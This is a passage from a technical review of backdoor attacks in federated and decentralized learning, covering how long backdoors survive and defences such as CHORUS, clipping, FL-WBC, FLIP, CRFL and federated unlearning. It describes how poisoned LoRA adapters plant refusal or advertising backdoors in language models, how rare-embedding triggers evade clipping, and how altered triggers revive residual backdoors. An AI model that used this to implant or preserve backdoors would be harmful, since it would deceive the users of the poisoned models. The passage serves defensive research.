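P-Trojan's 100% ASR in the last stage depended on the user mixing clean film reviews into the new training data, a continual-learning method called replay. Without replay, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's ASR fell to 67% and its accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%, compared with 100% and 88% with replay. Freezing some of the parameters also kept the ASR at 100%, but the model learned much less of the new task, solving only 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% without freezing.

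This complicates the earlier point that honest participants have no reason to protect a backdoor, because they may have good reason to protect an old skill, and P-Trojan ties the backdoor to it. Replay doesn't preserve every backdoor, though. The backdoor optimised only for initial success ended at 17% and 29% with the same replay.

### Stopping poisoned adapters before they spread

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that fine-tune a language model together without a server. Each of 16 participants trained a LoRA adapter, exchanged it with three neighbours, and averaged its own adapter with the three it received. In all 24 rounds, one malicious participant sent a poisoned adapter that taught the model to refuse any request containing a trigger word.

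Averaging by honest participants spread this backdoor rather than diluting it. A neighbour that absorbed part of the backdoor passed it on in the next round. In one setting, the attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours stayed near normal for about ten rounds and then climbed above 50%. By the end of training, their average rate was between 48% and 63% across four combinations of model and dataset.

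The proposed defence, CHORUS, checks each adapter before averaging. The receiver shows the model an example of a refusal and measures how readily the model copies it, because a model with a backdoored adapter tends to copy it more readily than one with a clean adapter. The receiver also looks for a phrase that the sender's adapter seems to have memorised but its own has not. All receivers of an adapter share their evidence and vote on the copying test.

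CHORUS caught every poisoned adapter and kept the neighbours' average ASR at or below 2.2%, while rejecting at most 4.7% of honest adapters. It made the process three to four times slower. These results concern backdoors that cause refusals. CHORUS keeps poisoned adapters out but has no step for removing a backdoor that a participant has already absorbed. If the receiver's own adapter already contained the backdoor, the test for memorised phrases would probably classify the attacker's phrase as ordinary.

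This weakness could matter more under federated averaging, because all clients start each round from the same global model, so one successful attack would contaminate every client's reference. The server could run the tests itself, but it would need suitable prompts and access to individual adapters.

### What carries over to federated averaging

The argument about strength and alignment should also apply here. If each honest client takes one small step, FedAvg moves the model along the average of their gradients, so $g_h$ becomes that average. A backdoor can then survive despite conflicting with some clients' data if it agrees with enough of the other clients' data. This fits Dai and Li's finding that some classes of honest data erase a backdoor while others help preserve it.

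The survival rates themselves don't carry over. P-Trojan and PersistBD assume an attacker who controls the whole model before release, while a malicious client has to work through averaging and perhaps a cap on its updates. LoRA can dilute its contribution further, because servers usually average $A$ and $B$ separately. Suppose one client in ten changes them by $\delta A$ and $\delta B$, and the other nine leave them alone. The averaged adapter is

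$$\left(B + \tfrac{1}{10}\delta B\right)\left(A + \tfrac{1}{10}\delta A\right) = BA + \tfrac{1}{10}\left(\delta B\,A + B\,\delta A\right) + \tfrac{1}{100}\,\delta B\,\delta A .$$

Any part of the backdoor that depends on changes to both matrices shrinks to a hundredth instead of a tenth.

If the pretrained model already contains a backdoor before federated training begins, LoRA leaves the weights that hold it intact however long training lasts, because clients never change $W_0$. The adapter might learn to counteract those weights, but honest clients train without the trigger, so their updates are unlikely to teach it that. None of the studies described here tests P-Trojan or PersistBD in this federated setting.

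Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It is also unclear whether this holds under FedAvg, where the number of clients that hold the poison may matter as well. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models with rank-4 adapters and ten clients. The ASR rose from under 1% to over 60% as the share of clients with poisoned data rose from 10% to 40%. The total amount of poison may have risen too, so the test doesn't fully separate its effect from that of the number of poisoned clients.

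That experiment doesn't measure decay, because the honest clients unknowingly kept the poisoned examples in their data for all 100 rounds. Biswas and colleagues likewise kept their attacker active throughout. Most federated language-model results on decay come from older and smaller models, such as those Zhang and colleagues used to test Neurotoxin.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, consider a malicious server that plants an advertising backdoor in a question-answering model. The server waits until the last round and poisons the finished model just before release, because the researchers expect honest updates to weaken any backdoor planted earlier. They assume this and don't measure how quickly the backdoor would fade.

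## How defenders can speed up forgetting

A defender who suspects a backdoor can keep training and wait for it to fade, which requires no extra work but may take 20 rounds or several thousand. The defender can also discard the model and retrain from scratch without the malicious clients. This removes the backdoor completely, but it repeats all the training done so far and only helps if the defender knows which clients to exclude. Researchers have proposed methods that aim to be faster than waiting and to need less computation than retraining.

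The choice of method depends mostly on whether the server operator knows which client planted the backdoor. If so, the operator can try to undo that client's contribution. Otherwise, the operator can only change how all clients train, for example by raising the honest clients' learning rate or weight decay, as Lachnit and Karame did.

### Further training on trusted data

A server with its own clean data can fine-tune the global model on it. It doesn't have to wait for clients, it can choose the learning rate, and averaging doesn't dilute the repair. In language-model tests by Zhan and colleagues, clean fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but less of the one they had designed to survive it.

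Training the model on trusted data at the server can speed up the fading that client training causes. In the linear model, the server's steps shrink the displacement as a client's do, but at a rate set by the curvature of the loss on the trusted data. If those data don't exercise the parameters that hold the backdoor, the loss is as flat for the server as it was for the clients, and the extra training does little to remove the backdoor. A small trusted dataset makes this more likely, and long training on it could also reduce the model's accuracy on everyone else's data. Many federated servers have no suitable dataset.

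### Clipping updates and adding noise

Clipping limits the length of each client's update. If the limit is $M$, the server replaces the update $\Delta_k$ with

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)} ,$$

which leaves short updates alone and shrinks long ones to length $M$. With 30 equally weighted clients and a limit of 3, one malicious client can move the global model by at most 0.1 per round.

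*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested limits on update length using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The server sampled 30 clients per round, one of them always malicious, and the attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in most earlier work, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those same 7s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to every parameter weakened the attack further, again with little loss of accuracy.

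Clipping limits how much the attacker can add in each round, so that the honest clients' training can keep up. It doesn't erase a backdoor by itself, and it can even slow the repair of one that is already in the model. If the server clips each update to a maximum length of $M$, the average update is also at most $M$ long, so honest clients need at least $\ell/M$ rounds to undo a displacement of length $\ell$. Clipping therefore helps most if the server starts before the attack and sets the limit just above the length of a normal honest update.

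Noise works against a backdoor that is already in the model, though it doesn't pull the parameters back towards their clean values. Training soon corrects the noise in directions where the honest loss is steep, but in flat directions, independent noise from each round builds up in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. With a standard deviation of 0.025 per round, it would shift an otherwise untouched parameter by about 0.25 over 100 rounds, which may be enough to disrupt a backdoor that depends on that parameter. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance, but a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation, so anyone repeating the experiment should be careful with this setting. If 0.025 is the variance, the noise is more than six times as strong.

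In later tests, the protection depended heavily on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without affecting main-task accuracy. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still had ASRs of 60% to 70% with clipping, and extra noise lowered two of these only to 55% and 57%.

Text models pose a particular problem because an attacker can plant a backdoor in the embeddings of a few rare words. Such an update is short, so clipping, which limits an update's length, hardly affects it. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tested this attack. With the tightest clipping that didn't reduce main-task accuracy, the backdoor was almost as strong at the end of training as it was without clipping. Its ASR stayed at about 75% even when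 the server added enough noise to interfere noticeably with the main task.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found the same trade-off in word prediction. Clipping and noise strong enough to make their backdoor ineffective also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. Clipping weakened the backdoor more than noise did, because model replacement needs a large update. With weaker settings, the attack still worked if the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 clients in a single round.

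### FL-WBC and the directions that honest training leaves alone

Adding noise to every parameter damages the main task along with the backdoor. FL-WBC (for "white blood cell"), which Sun and colleagues based on their analysis of flat directions, adds noise only to parameters for which the honest clients' loss seems to be flat. Honest clients run this defence during local training and need no information about the attacker.

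After each ordinary training step, the client compares the latest change in every parameter $j$ with the change one step earlier:

$$u_j = \frac{\big|(w_{s+1,j}-w_{s,j})-(w_{s,j}-w_{s-1,j})\big|}{\eta} .$$

For plain gradient descent, $u_j$ is how much the gradient along that parameter changed between the two steps. A small value suggests little curvature. The client then draws a random number $\nu_j$ from a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often than a normal distribution does. If $u_j \le |\nu_j|$, the client adds $\eta\nu_j$ to the parameter. Otherwise, it leaves the parameter unchanged. The client needs extra storage only for two earlier copies of the model.

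The test takes little compute but is imprecise. The gradient can change where the loss is flat because successive batches contain different examples, and it can stay the same in a curved direction because the model has barely moved. The second error matters less, because honest clients' training will counteract noise in a curved direction.

Sun and colleagues tested FL-WBC on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against the same strong attack that had got past the server's filters. The attack used either one or ten mislabelled images. In the single-image tests, they counted the attack as gone once the model's confidence in the wrong label fell below 50%. The table compares FL-WBC with a defence that adds noise to all parameters.

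| Test | FL-WBC | Noise on every parameter |
|---|---|---|
| One image, even data | 1 round, under 5% accuracy lost | More than 5 rounds at the same cost |
| One image, uneven data | Up to 5 rounds, under 5% lost | More than 10 rounds at the same cost |
| Ten images, even data | 1 round, under 3% lost | 1 round, over 9% lost |
| Ten images, uneven data | 1 round, under 10% lost | 1 round, about 40% lost |

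Uneven data across clients make it harder to speed up forgetting. A client with images from only a few classes trains only part of the network, so its loss is flat in more directions along which a backdoor can survive.

For the single image, FL-WBC clearly worked better than waiting, since the attack's effect lasted more than ten rounds when the server relied on robust averaging alone. With ten images, the advantage was smaller. When the server took the median of the clients' values, the attack faded within 5 to 8 rounds without FL-WBC. Using both methods together lowered main-task accuracy by up to 7%. Because the server doesn't detect when an attack has occurred, honest clients have to add noise in every round.

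The defence comes with a theorem that gives a minimum for how far the attack's displacement moves from its original value after the attack. This does not guarantee that the backdoor fades, because the displacement can move a long way without getting shorter, or without the model losing the attacker's behaviour. The proof also assumes that the added noise removes nearly all the flat directions, which is much of what a defender would want it to prove.

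The minimum is inversely proportional to the number of clients per round. We should expect this weakness because each client draws its own noise, and averaging cancels much of it. The standard deviation of the noise in the global model is about 32% of that in one client's copy with ten clients, and about 3% with 1,000. A server that trains on phones would need much stronger noise per client than these experiments used.

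Sun and colleagues expect FL-WBC to work against backdoors with triggers too, but they didn't test any. A trigger has to work on many different inputs, so their results for one or ten chosen images don't show how quickly the defence would remove such a backdoor.

### FLIP and reconstructed triggers

Honest clients would counteract the backdoor if they trained normally on images with the attacker's trigger and the correct labels. *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) proposes that they make these images themselves. They don't know the trigger, so they have to reconstruct it from the model's behaviour.

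The client looks for the smallest patch that makes the current global model assign its images to some other class. It represents the patch by a mask $m$, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern $a$, and stamps them on an image $x$ to get

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,a .$$

It then adjusts $m$ and $a$ to minimise

$$L(x', y) + c\,\lVert m\rVert_1 ,$$

where $y$ is the class it is testing as the attacker's possible target, $L$ is the model's error, and the second term penalises large patches. A backdoor should give the model an unusually easy route to one class, so the search tends to find something close to the attacker's trigger. The client stamps the result on its own images, keeps their true labels, and trains on these together with its ordinary data.

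In the linear model, the extra images add curvature along the weights that respond to the trigger, where there may have been none. Unlike a higher learning rate, FLIP therefore changes what honest training can erase.

Testing every pair of classes would be slow, so each client first does a rough search for each target class, stores the results, and focuses on the pairs that seem most useful. A client can train in both directions between two classes only if it has more than five images of each. During continuous attacks, FLIP also rejects any input if the model's confidence is below 30% or 40%, depending on the dataset.

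The tests began after the model had converged. Four of the ten clients in an attack round were malicious. Each malicious client took part once in the single-shot attack and in every round of the continuous attack.

| Attack and dataset | ASR without defence | ASR with FLIP | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot, digits | 80.1% | 0.1% | 97.6% | 96.1% |
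| Single-shot, clothing | 96.7% | 3.2% | 81.0% | 78.2% |
| Single-shot, CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 7.8% | 77.5% | 73.4% |
| Continuous, digits | 100.0% | 1.9% | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Continuous, clothing | 100.0% | 17.7% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| Continuous, CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 22.9% | 77.8% | 71.3% |

The team compared all the defences in the same round, when the ASR without any defence was still at least 80%, so up to that point FLIP did much better than waiting for the backdoor to fade. But the single-shot attack was easy to stop by other means. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine rival defences had a lower ASR than FLIP, and several of them also had higher main-task accuracy.

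The continuous attack is the better test. Zhang, Tao and colleagues conclude that every existing defence failed against it, but their results don't quite support that. Krum, a rule that keeps the client update most similar to its neighbours, held the ASR on digits to 0.1%. On clothing images, Krum had an ASR of 20.0% and an accuracy of 73.2%, and did about as well as FLIP. FLIP's advantage over Krum is clear only on CIFAR-10, where Krum's accuracy fell to 40.3%.

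The team also proves that if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one, the model's loss on triggered inputs is at least as high with FLIP as without it, though the improvement could be small. The proof covers a one-layer classifier with one honest and one malicious client. How close the reconstruction must be depends on the real trigger, so a defender who doesn't know that trigger can't check whether the condition holds.

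FLIP will tend to fail when the search finds the wrong trigger. The experiments used fixed patches, and the paper leaves triggers that vary between images to future work. A semantic trigger, such as a striped wall, doesn't correspond to one small patch that a client could stamp on every picture. Clients also have to repeat the search as the global model changes, which takes local computation that waiting for the backdoor to fade doesn't require.

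### CRFL and its contraction factor

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), short for "certifiably robust federated learning", can certify that the final model gives an input the same label as it would have without a past attack, as long as the attacker's changes to the training examples were below a certain size. The label may still be wrong, because the unattacked model can make mistakes too.

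In each round, the server averages the clients' updates as usual. It then shrinks the whole model if the length of its parameter vector exceeds a limit $\rho$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter before sending the model out. After training, the server makes each prediction by majority vote among 1,000 noisy copies of the final model. The wider the margin of the vote, the larger the attack that the certificate covers.

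The proof compares the distribution of the poisoned model with that of the model from a clean run. It measures their difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the attack happens in round $t_0$ and training ends in round $T$, the theorem gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le C\prod_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\sigma_t}\right)-1\right) ,$$

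where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The constant $C$ depends on the attack round. It grows with the number of malicious clients, the share of poisoned examples in their data, the size of the trigger and how much the attackers enlarge their updates.

Each factor in the product comes from one later round. After clipping, the poisoned and clean models both have length at most $\rho$, so they are at most $2\rho$ apart. The server then adds noise, which makes the two partly indistinguishable. For normal distributions whose centres are a distance $d$ apart, the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$. Setting $d = 2\rho$ gives the factor in the theorem, and a standard inequality shows that the divergence shrinks at least as fast. (A lemma in the appendix prints $d/\sigma$ in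 place of $d/2\sigma$, but the proof uses the correct form.)

How quickly the bound shrinks depends entirely on the ratio of the limit to the noise:

| $\rho/\sigma$ | Factor per round | Bound left after 10 rounds | Bound left after 1,000 rounds | Rounds to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 2.2% | practically 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 63% | practically 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.9973 | 97% | 6.7% | 256 |
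| 4 | 0.99994 | 99.9% | 94% | about 10,900 |
| 5 | 0.9999994 | over 99.99% | 99.94% | about 1.2 million |

At a ratio of 1, ten rounds make the largest trigger that the certificate can cover almost seven times as large, because that size varies with the inverse square root of the product. At a ratio of 5, a thousand rounds make almost no difference.

A ratio of 1 would also make the model useless. The server adds noise to each parameter separately, so in a model with $n$ parameters the noise has length about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Xie and colleagues' digit classifier has 784 inputs and ten classes, which gives 7,840 weights and noise about $89\sigma$ long. If $\rho = \sigma$, the noise is about 89 times as long as the model. When the server next clips the mixture to length $\rho$, only about 1% of what the model had learned remains. The clients' 30 small local steps per round could do little to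 restore it.

The same problem arises at any ratio that gives useful contraction. At a ratio of 3, the noise would be longer than any model with more than nine parameters. The problem gets worse in larger networks because $\sqrt{n}$ grows with the number of parameters.

The experiments used far less noise. In the default settings, $\sigma$ was 0.01 and $\rho$ started at 2 or more, so the ratio was at least 200. At that ratio, the contraction factor differs from 1 by less than $10^{-8600}$. Xie and colleagues found that longer training didn't increase the largest trigger they could certify, which they attributed to numerical problems in computing $\Phi$. Exact arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the true factor is so close to 1. Their certificates therefore depend on the constant $C$ and the margin of the vote, and later rounds contribute practically nothing.

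*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* confirms the trade-off by testing CRFL against its own attack, F3BA. CRFL stopped the attack when it added enough noise for the certificate to cover the attacker's trigger in every round, but main-task accuracy fell drastically.

All the contraction that the theorem guarantees comes from clipping and noise. Xie and colleagues explain it as honest fine-tuning in later rounds reducing the effect of the poison, but the contraction factor doesn't depend on the honest clients' data or learning rate. The proof holds for any honest training procedure, provided it is the same in the poisoned and clean runs.

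In practice, honest training can still bring the poisoned and clean models closer together. When the team attacked the one-layer digit classifier in rounds 20, 40 and 60, the distance between the two models fell in the rounds after each attack. The certificate doesn't capture this decay. The theorem also assumes a convex loss (bowl-shaped, without separate valleys), which most neural networks don't have. It covers one attack round followed only by honest rounds, although the team suggests an extension to repeated attacks.

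### Tracing a backdoor to its source

All of these methods leave the attacker free to take part again. A server that can identify the malicious client can exclude it and then try to remove what it added. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) divides detection methods into those that test updates against trusted data and those that look for unusual patterns among the updates.

FLTrust is an example of the first kind. The server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more trust to clients whose updates resemble the result. FLDetector, an example of the second, checks whether each client's updates are consistent over time, which requires a lot of computation. Methods of the second kind generally need most clients to be honest, because otherwise malicious updates may look normal.

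These methods are unreliable. When Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested FLTrust against their continuous attack, the attack success rate was still 21% on digits, 35% on clothing and 69% on CIFAR-10. A server that removes the wrong client's contribution loses useful training and leaves the backdoor in place.

Tracing is even harder if someone discovers the backdoor long after the attack. The malicious update may be hundreds of rounds old, and the server can examine it only if it kept a copy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image model has 2.7 million parameters, so one update takes about 10.8 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Keeping ten updates per round for 1,000 rounds would take 108 gigabytes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same archive would take 140 terabytes uncompressed, even at two bytes per parameter.

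Besides the storage required, Romandini and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the server could use the saved updates to reconstruct clients' private data. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. This protects privacy but removes the evidence needed for tracing.

### Reversing a client's training

Once the server has identified a malicious client, it needs to remove that client's influence from the model. The task is much the same when a hospital leaves a project and wants its data forgotten. Researchers call this federated unlearning, and they compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without the client.

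In *Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022), the departing client reverses its own training by raising its loss $F_i$, which ordinary training lowers. The loss has no maximum, so raising it without a limit would move the parameters towards a model no better than a random one. The client therefore has to keep its parameters within a distance $r$ of a reference model $w_{\text{ref}}$, the average of the other clients' latest models.

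The client starts at the reference model and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\big(w + \eta\,\nabla F_i(w)\big) ,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ moves the parameters back to the nearest permitted point if the step has taken them too far. It sends the result to the server, and the remaining clients train for a few rounds to restore the model's accuracy on their own data.

Halimi and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of digits, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, and CIFAR-10. They put a backdoor in the departing client's data as one way to measure whether the model had forgotten that client. They report performance comparable to retraining, with between a twenty-fourth and a fifth of the communication.

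The reference model still contains most of a backdoor that is already established. It averages the other clients' models and leaves out the departing client's latest one, but the other clients began that round from a global model that already contained the backdoor. The reverse training therefore has to remove the backdoor, by making the model less likely to give triggered images the attacker's label.

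The method's main limitation as a defence is that the reverse training needs the poisoned examples, which only the malicious client has. That client would also have to carry out the procedure faithfully, which an attacker has no reason to do. The method fits better when an honest organisation finds that someone else has poisoned its data, because the organisation has the necessary examples and is likely to cooperate.

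The final honest rounds also complicate the comparison with waiting, because they would erase part of the backdoor even without the reverse step. To measure what that step contributes, a test should run the same number of honest rounds from the original model and compare the two ASRs.

### Subtracting stored updates

If the client won't cooperate but the server has kept its updates, the server can subtract them from the current model. This sounds exact, but the model has changed since the attack. Suppose a malicious update moved the global model by $b$, and honest training has since left a share $r$ of that displacement in some direction. Subtracting the original $b$ leaves

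$$rb - b = -(1-r)\,b .$$

Subtraction works best in flat directions, where waiting fails, because $r$ is 1 there and subtraction removes the displacement completely. It does the most damage in steep directions, where waiting would have been enough. In those directions $r$ may be close to 0, which means honest training has already removed nearly all of the displacement, so subtraction adds a new one, almost as large, in the opposite direction.

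A few honest rounds repair the damage in steep directions. In moderately steep directions, if half the displacement remained before subtraction, an equal and opposite one remains afterwards and takes just as long to fade. It probably won't produce the attacker's label, but it may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The published methods deal with this differently, and the table compares them with retraining and with reversal by the client. All the descriptions except that of reversal follow Romandini and colleagues.

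| Method | What the server must have kept | Work needed for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Nothing | The whole of training, without the client |
| Reversal by the client | Nothing | Reverse training, then a few honest rounds |
| FAST | All client updates and a small dataset | Subtraction, then extra training on the server |
| FedEraser | Clients' past updates | Recalibration by the remaining clients, for up to as many rounds as the original training |
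| FedRecover | All client updates | Estimated honest updates, with periodic corrections and final tuning by clients |
| NoT | Nothing | Reversing the sign of some weights, then honest rounds |
| FedUP | Client models from the last round | Setting some weights to zero, then a few honest rounds |

FAST subtracts the malicious contributions, checking along the way whether the model's accuracy improves. FedRecover is closer to the approach that follows from the linear model. It uses the stored updates to estimate what the honest clients would have sent without the attack, with an approximate Hessian to account for the changed starting point. If that estimate is good, the server gets most of the benefit of retraining with much less work by the clients, though it still needs the full archive.

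### Resetting the weights tied to the attacker

A server without an archive can disrupt parts of the current model and let honest clients retrain them. One method, NoT, reverses the sign of weights without checking which ones the malicious client influenced. This can remove a backdoor, but it also destroys useful learning, and Romandini and colleagues found that NoT needed more recovery rounds than their own method.

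FedUP is more selective about which weights it removes. It compares, weight by weight, the models that honest and malicious clients sent in the latest round. In selected layers of the global model, it then zeroes the large weights on which the two groups differ most. The remaining clients train for a few more rounds so that the zeroed weights can grow back where the honest task needs them.

Size alone would be a poor guide to which weights to prune, because honest and malicious clients rely on many of the same large weights. A weight of 2 in both groups' models probably serves the main task, so a better candidate for pruning is a weight that is 2 in the malicious models and −1 in the honest ones. Romandini and colleagues prune only certain layers because removing connections throughout the network would make it unstable.

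In reported tests of three networks on two datasets, with evenly and unevenly distributed data, FedUP reduced accuracy on the attacker's examples to the level of a model retrained from scratch. It also preserved the model's performance on honest data and ran faster than the methods it was compared with. FedUP limits how often anyone can trigger it, because attackers could otherwise abuse unlearning to disrupt training.

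FedUP requires a correct list of malicious clients, an honest majority, and an attack that is visible in the latest round. If the malicious client left 200 rounds ago, the server has no recent model from it to compare. The method therefore suits attacks that the server catches in progress. Faster forgetting would be most valuable against an old backdoor that is fading slowly, but FedUP can't remove one unless the server saved the client's model at the time.

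Even when a server can remove a backdoor, doing so may be no faster than waiting for it to fade. The ordinary backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' Reddit test lasted 11 rounds, and a server could easily take that long to identify the client and retrain the pruned weights. For a backdoor like Chameleon's, which lasted 1,106 rounds, a few rounds of recovery would be much faster than waiting.

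## What decay leaves unprotected

Waiting is the easiest response to a backdoor, but dismissing the threat because the backdoor will fade assumes that nobody uses the model in the meantime, that the operator can tell when the backdoor has gone, that a low ASR means it has gone, and that further training can only weaken it. It also assumes that the attacker stays away and did not strike too late in training for honest clients' updates to weaken the backdoor.

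### Harm while the backdoor fades

If people use the model while it trains, the harm depends on the whole ASR curve and not only on when it crosses a threshold. Suppose the model receives $n$ triggered inputs in every round. The expected number of successful attacks after the attack window is

$$n\sum_{t}\mathrm{ASR}(w_t) ,$$

or $n$ times the area under the curve. (Strictly, only the ASR above that of an unattacked model should count.) If the ASR starts at 100% and halves every $h$ rounds, the area is

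$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-t/h}\,dt = \frac{h}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,h .$$

A backdoor with a half-life of 11 rounds does as much total harm as it would in about 16 rounds at full strength, or about 1,600 wrong outputs at 100 triggered inputs per round. Half of those outputs come after the ASR has dropped below 50%, so a 50%-lifespan of 11 rounds doesn't count half the harm.

Real backdoors don't follow this curve exactly. The ordinary backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' Reddit test fell below 50% in 11 rounds and reached zero in 24, when an exponential curve would still be at 22%. If we join those points with straight lines, the area underneath equals about 11.5 rounds at full strength. The same rough method gives 76 rounds for their Neurotoxin backdoor.

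A slow tail can matter more than the initial drop. If the ASR levels off at 5 percentage points above the unattacked model's score, 1,000 further rounds add the equivalent of 50 rounds at full strength. This is about three times the total for the exponential curve.

Decay also doesn't prevent harm during the attack, as A3FL's results showed under Lachnit and Karame's tuned settings. In the Reddit test, the attacker took 40 rounds to bring the ordinary backdoor to a 100% attack success rate. If the rate rose steadily, those 40 rounds did as much harm as 20 at full strength, more than all the rounds of decay that followed.

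How long users are exposed depends on how quickly the server runs its rounds. Sixteen rounds take less than three hours if each lasts ten minutes, but more than two weeks if the server runs one a day.

Many operators don't give users the latest model after every round. Suppose an operator releases a copy every 100 rounds, and users keep it until the next release. The backdoor keeps fading on the server, but its ASR stays the same in the released copy. If the attack ends at a random point between releases and the half-life is 11 rounds, the average harm is still equivalent to about 16 rounds at full strength, but the risk is spread much less evenly. Most of the time the backdoor has practically gone by the next release, but in about one case in nine, users get a model with an ASR above 50% and keep it for 100 rounds. A device that never installs another update keeps the backdoor indefinitely.

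The area under the curve is a poor measure of harm if the attacker needs to succeed only once, for example to get past a face-recognition lock, because that attacker will use the trigger while the ASR is at its peak. Even a low ASR may be enough if the system allows repeated attempts. At an ASR of 5%, an attacker who tries 20 different images has a 64% chance of at least one success if the outcomes are independent.

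### Why an operator can't watch the backdoor fade

Researchers can plot the attack success rate (ASR) because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. An operator who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered images to test, and ordinary accuracy is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If one live input in 10,000 contained the trigger, a backdoor that worked every time would lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. When the true accuracy is 85%, a test on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.36 points, so the drop would be too small to detect.

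The operator could search for the trigger instead. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a patch for each class, much as FLIP does, and flags any class whose patch is unusually small. In *Badfu*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it on federated image models trained on CIFAR-10, counting a score below −2 as a sign of a backdoor. It flagged a harmless class in a clean model, at −2.24, and no class in a backdoored one, where the attacker's class scored −0.71. The scores also varied between repeated runs. The researchers suggest that federated models fit their training data less closely than centrally trained ones, which makes backdoor patterns harder to find. These results cover only one method on one network, but they give an operator little reason to rely on such a search.

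Without a measurement, the operator has to guess how long to wait. After 100 honest rounds, a backdoor with a half-life of 11 rounds has lost 99.8% of its strength, while one with a half-life of 1,000 rounds has lost only 7%. Main-task accuracy could be the same in both cases. The operator also has no usable guarantee, since later rounds add practically nothing to CRFL's certificates at the noise levels its developers used.

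An operator who finds the trigger can measure the backdoor's decay but has less need for that decay, because honest clients can then train the backdoor away, as they do in FLIP.

### What a low ASR leaves behind

In the linear model, the ASR can fall to almost zero while part of the displacement that carried the backdoor is still in the parameters. This residual backdoor does no harm as long as nobody adds to it and the original trigger doesn't work, but it could make the attacker's next attempt easier.

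In the earlier example with capped updates, each malicious turn added 1 unit, each round preserved 90% of the backdoor's strength, and the backdoor worked above a strength of 2. An attacker who starts from nothing needs three turns in a row to pass that threshold. An old backdoor that has faded to 1.5 has a low ASR, but a single new turn raises its strength to 2.35, which is above the threshold.

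**Changing the trigger.** Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for residual backdoors in image classifiers that had gone through one of six defences. They first identified the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the backdoored model. For each layer, they then compared how those neurons reacted to triggered images in the backdoored model $A$, the defended model $D$ and a clean model $C$. If $S_{X,A}$ is the similarity of model $X$ to the backdoored model, their measure is the average over all layers of

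$$\frac{S_{D,A}-S_{C,A}}{S_{A,A}-S_{C,A}} ,$$

which is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. Many defended models scored high even when their ASR was close to zero.

The measure probably reflects more than the backdoor. A defended model is an altered copy of the backdoored one, while the clean model was trained separately, so some of the similarity may come from inherited weights.

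The team also tested whether a slightly altered trigger would work on the defended models. On CIFAR-10, four of the six defences had cut the original trigger's ASR to an average of below 7% over seven attacks. With an altered trigger, the averages for these four were between 85% and 96%. The attacker who optimised the altered trigger could read the model's parameters, as a malicious client in federated learning can.

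Because optimised triggers can also work without a backdoor, Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same attack on clean models as a control:

| Dataset and network | ASR, never backdoored | ASR, backdoored and then defended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85% | 94% | 9 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 69% | 85% | 16 points |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 53% | 67% | 14 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 40% | 71% | 31 points |

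Only the difference can count as evidence of a residual backdoor. It is small for the combination that the paper's main results rely on and more convincing on Tiny ImageNet. When the attacker could only query the model, the difference for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 shrank to 3 points.

The test that most resembles honest training used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the average attack success rate of four backdoors from 93% to 57%, and altering the triggers raised it to 92%. The comparison with clean models covers only the image classifiers, so it is unclear how much of that increase depended on the old backdoors.

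In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested whether new poisoned data could revive a suppressed backdoor. Their defence first trains the model on clean images with random wrong labels, which makes it forget both its main task and the backdoor. It then restores the main task by retraining on correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack success rate from about 100% to between 1.2% and 3.7%, while main-task accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

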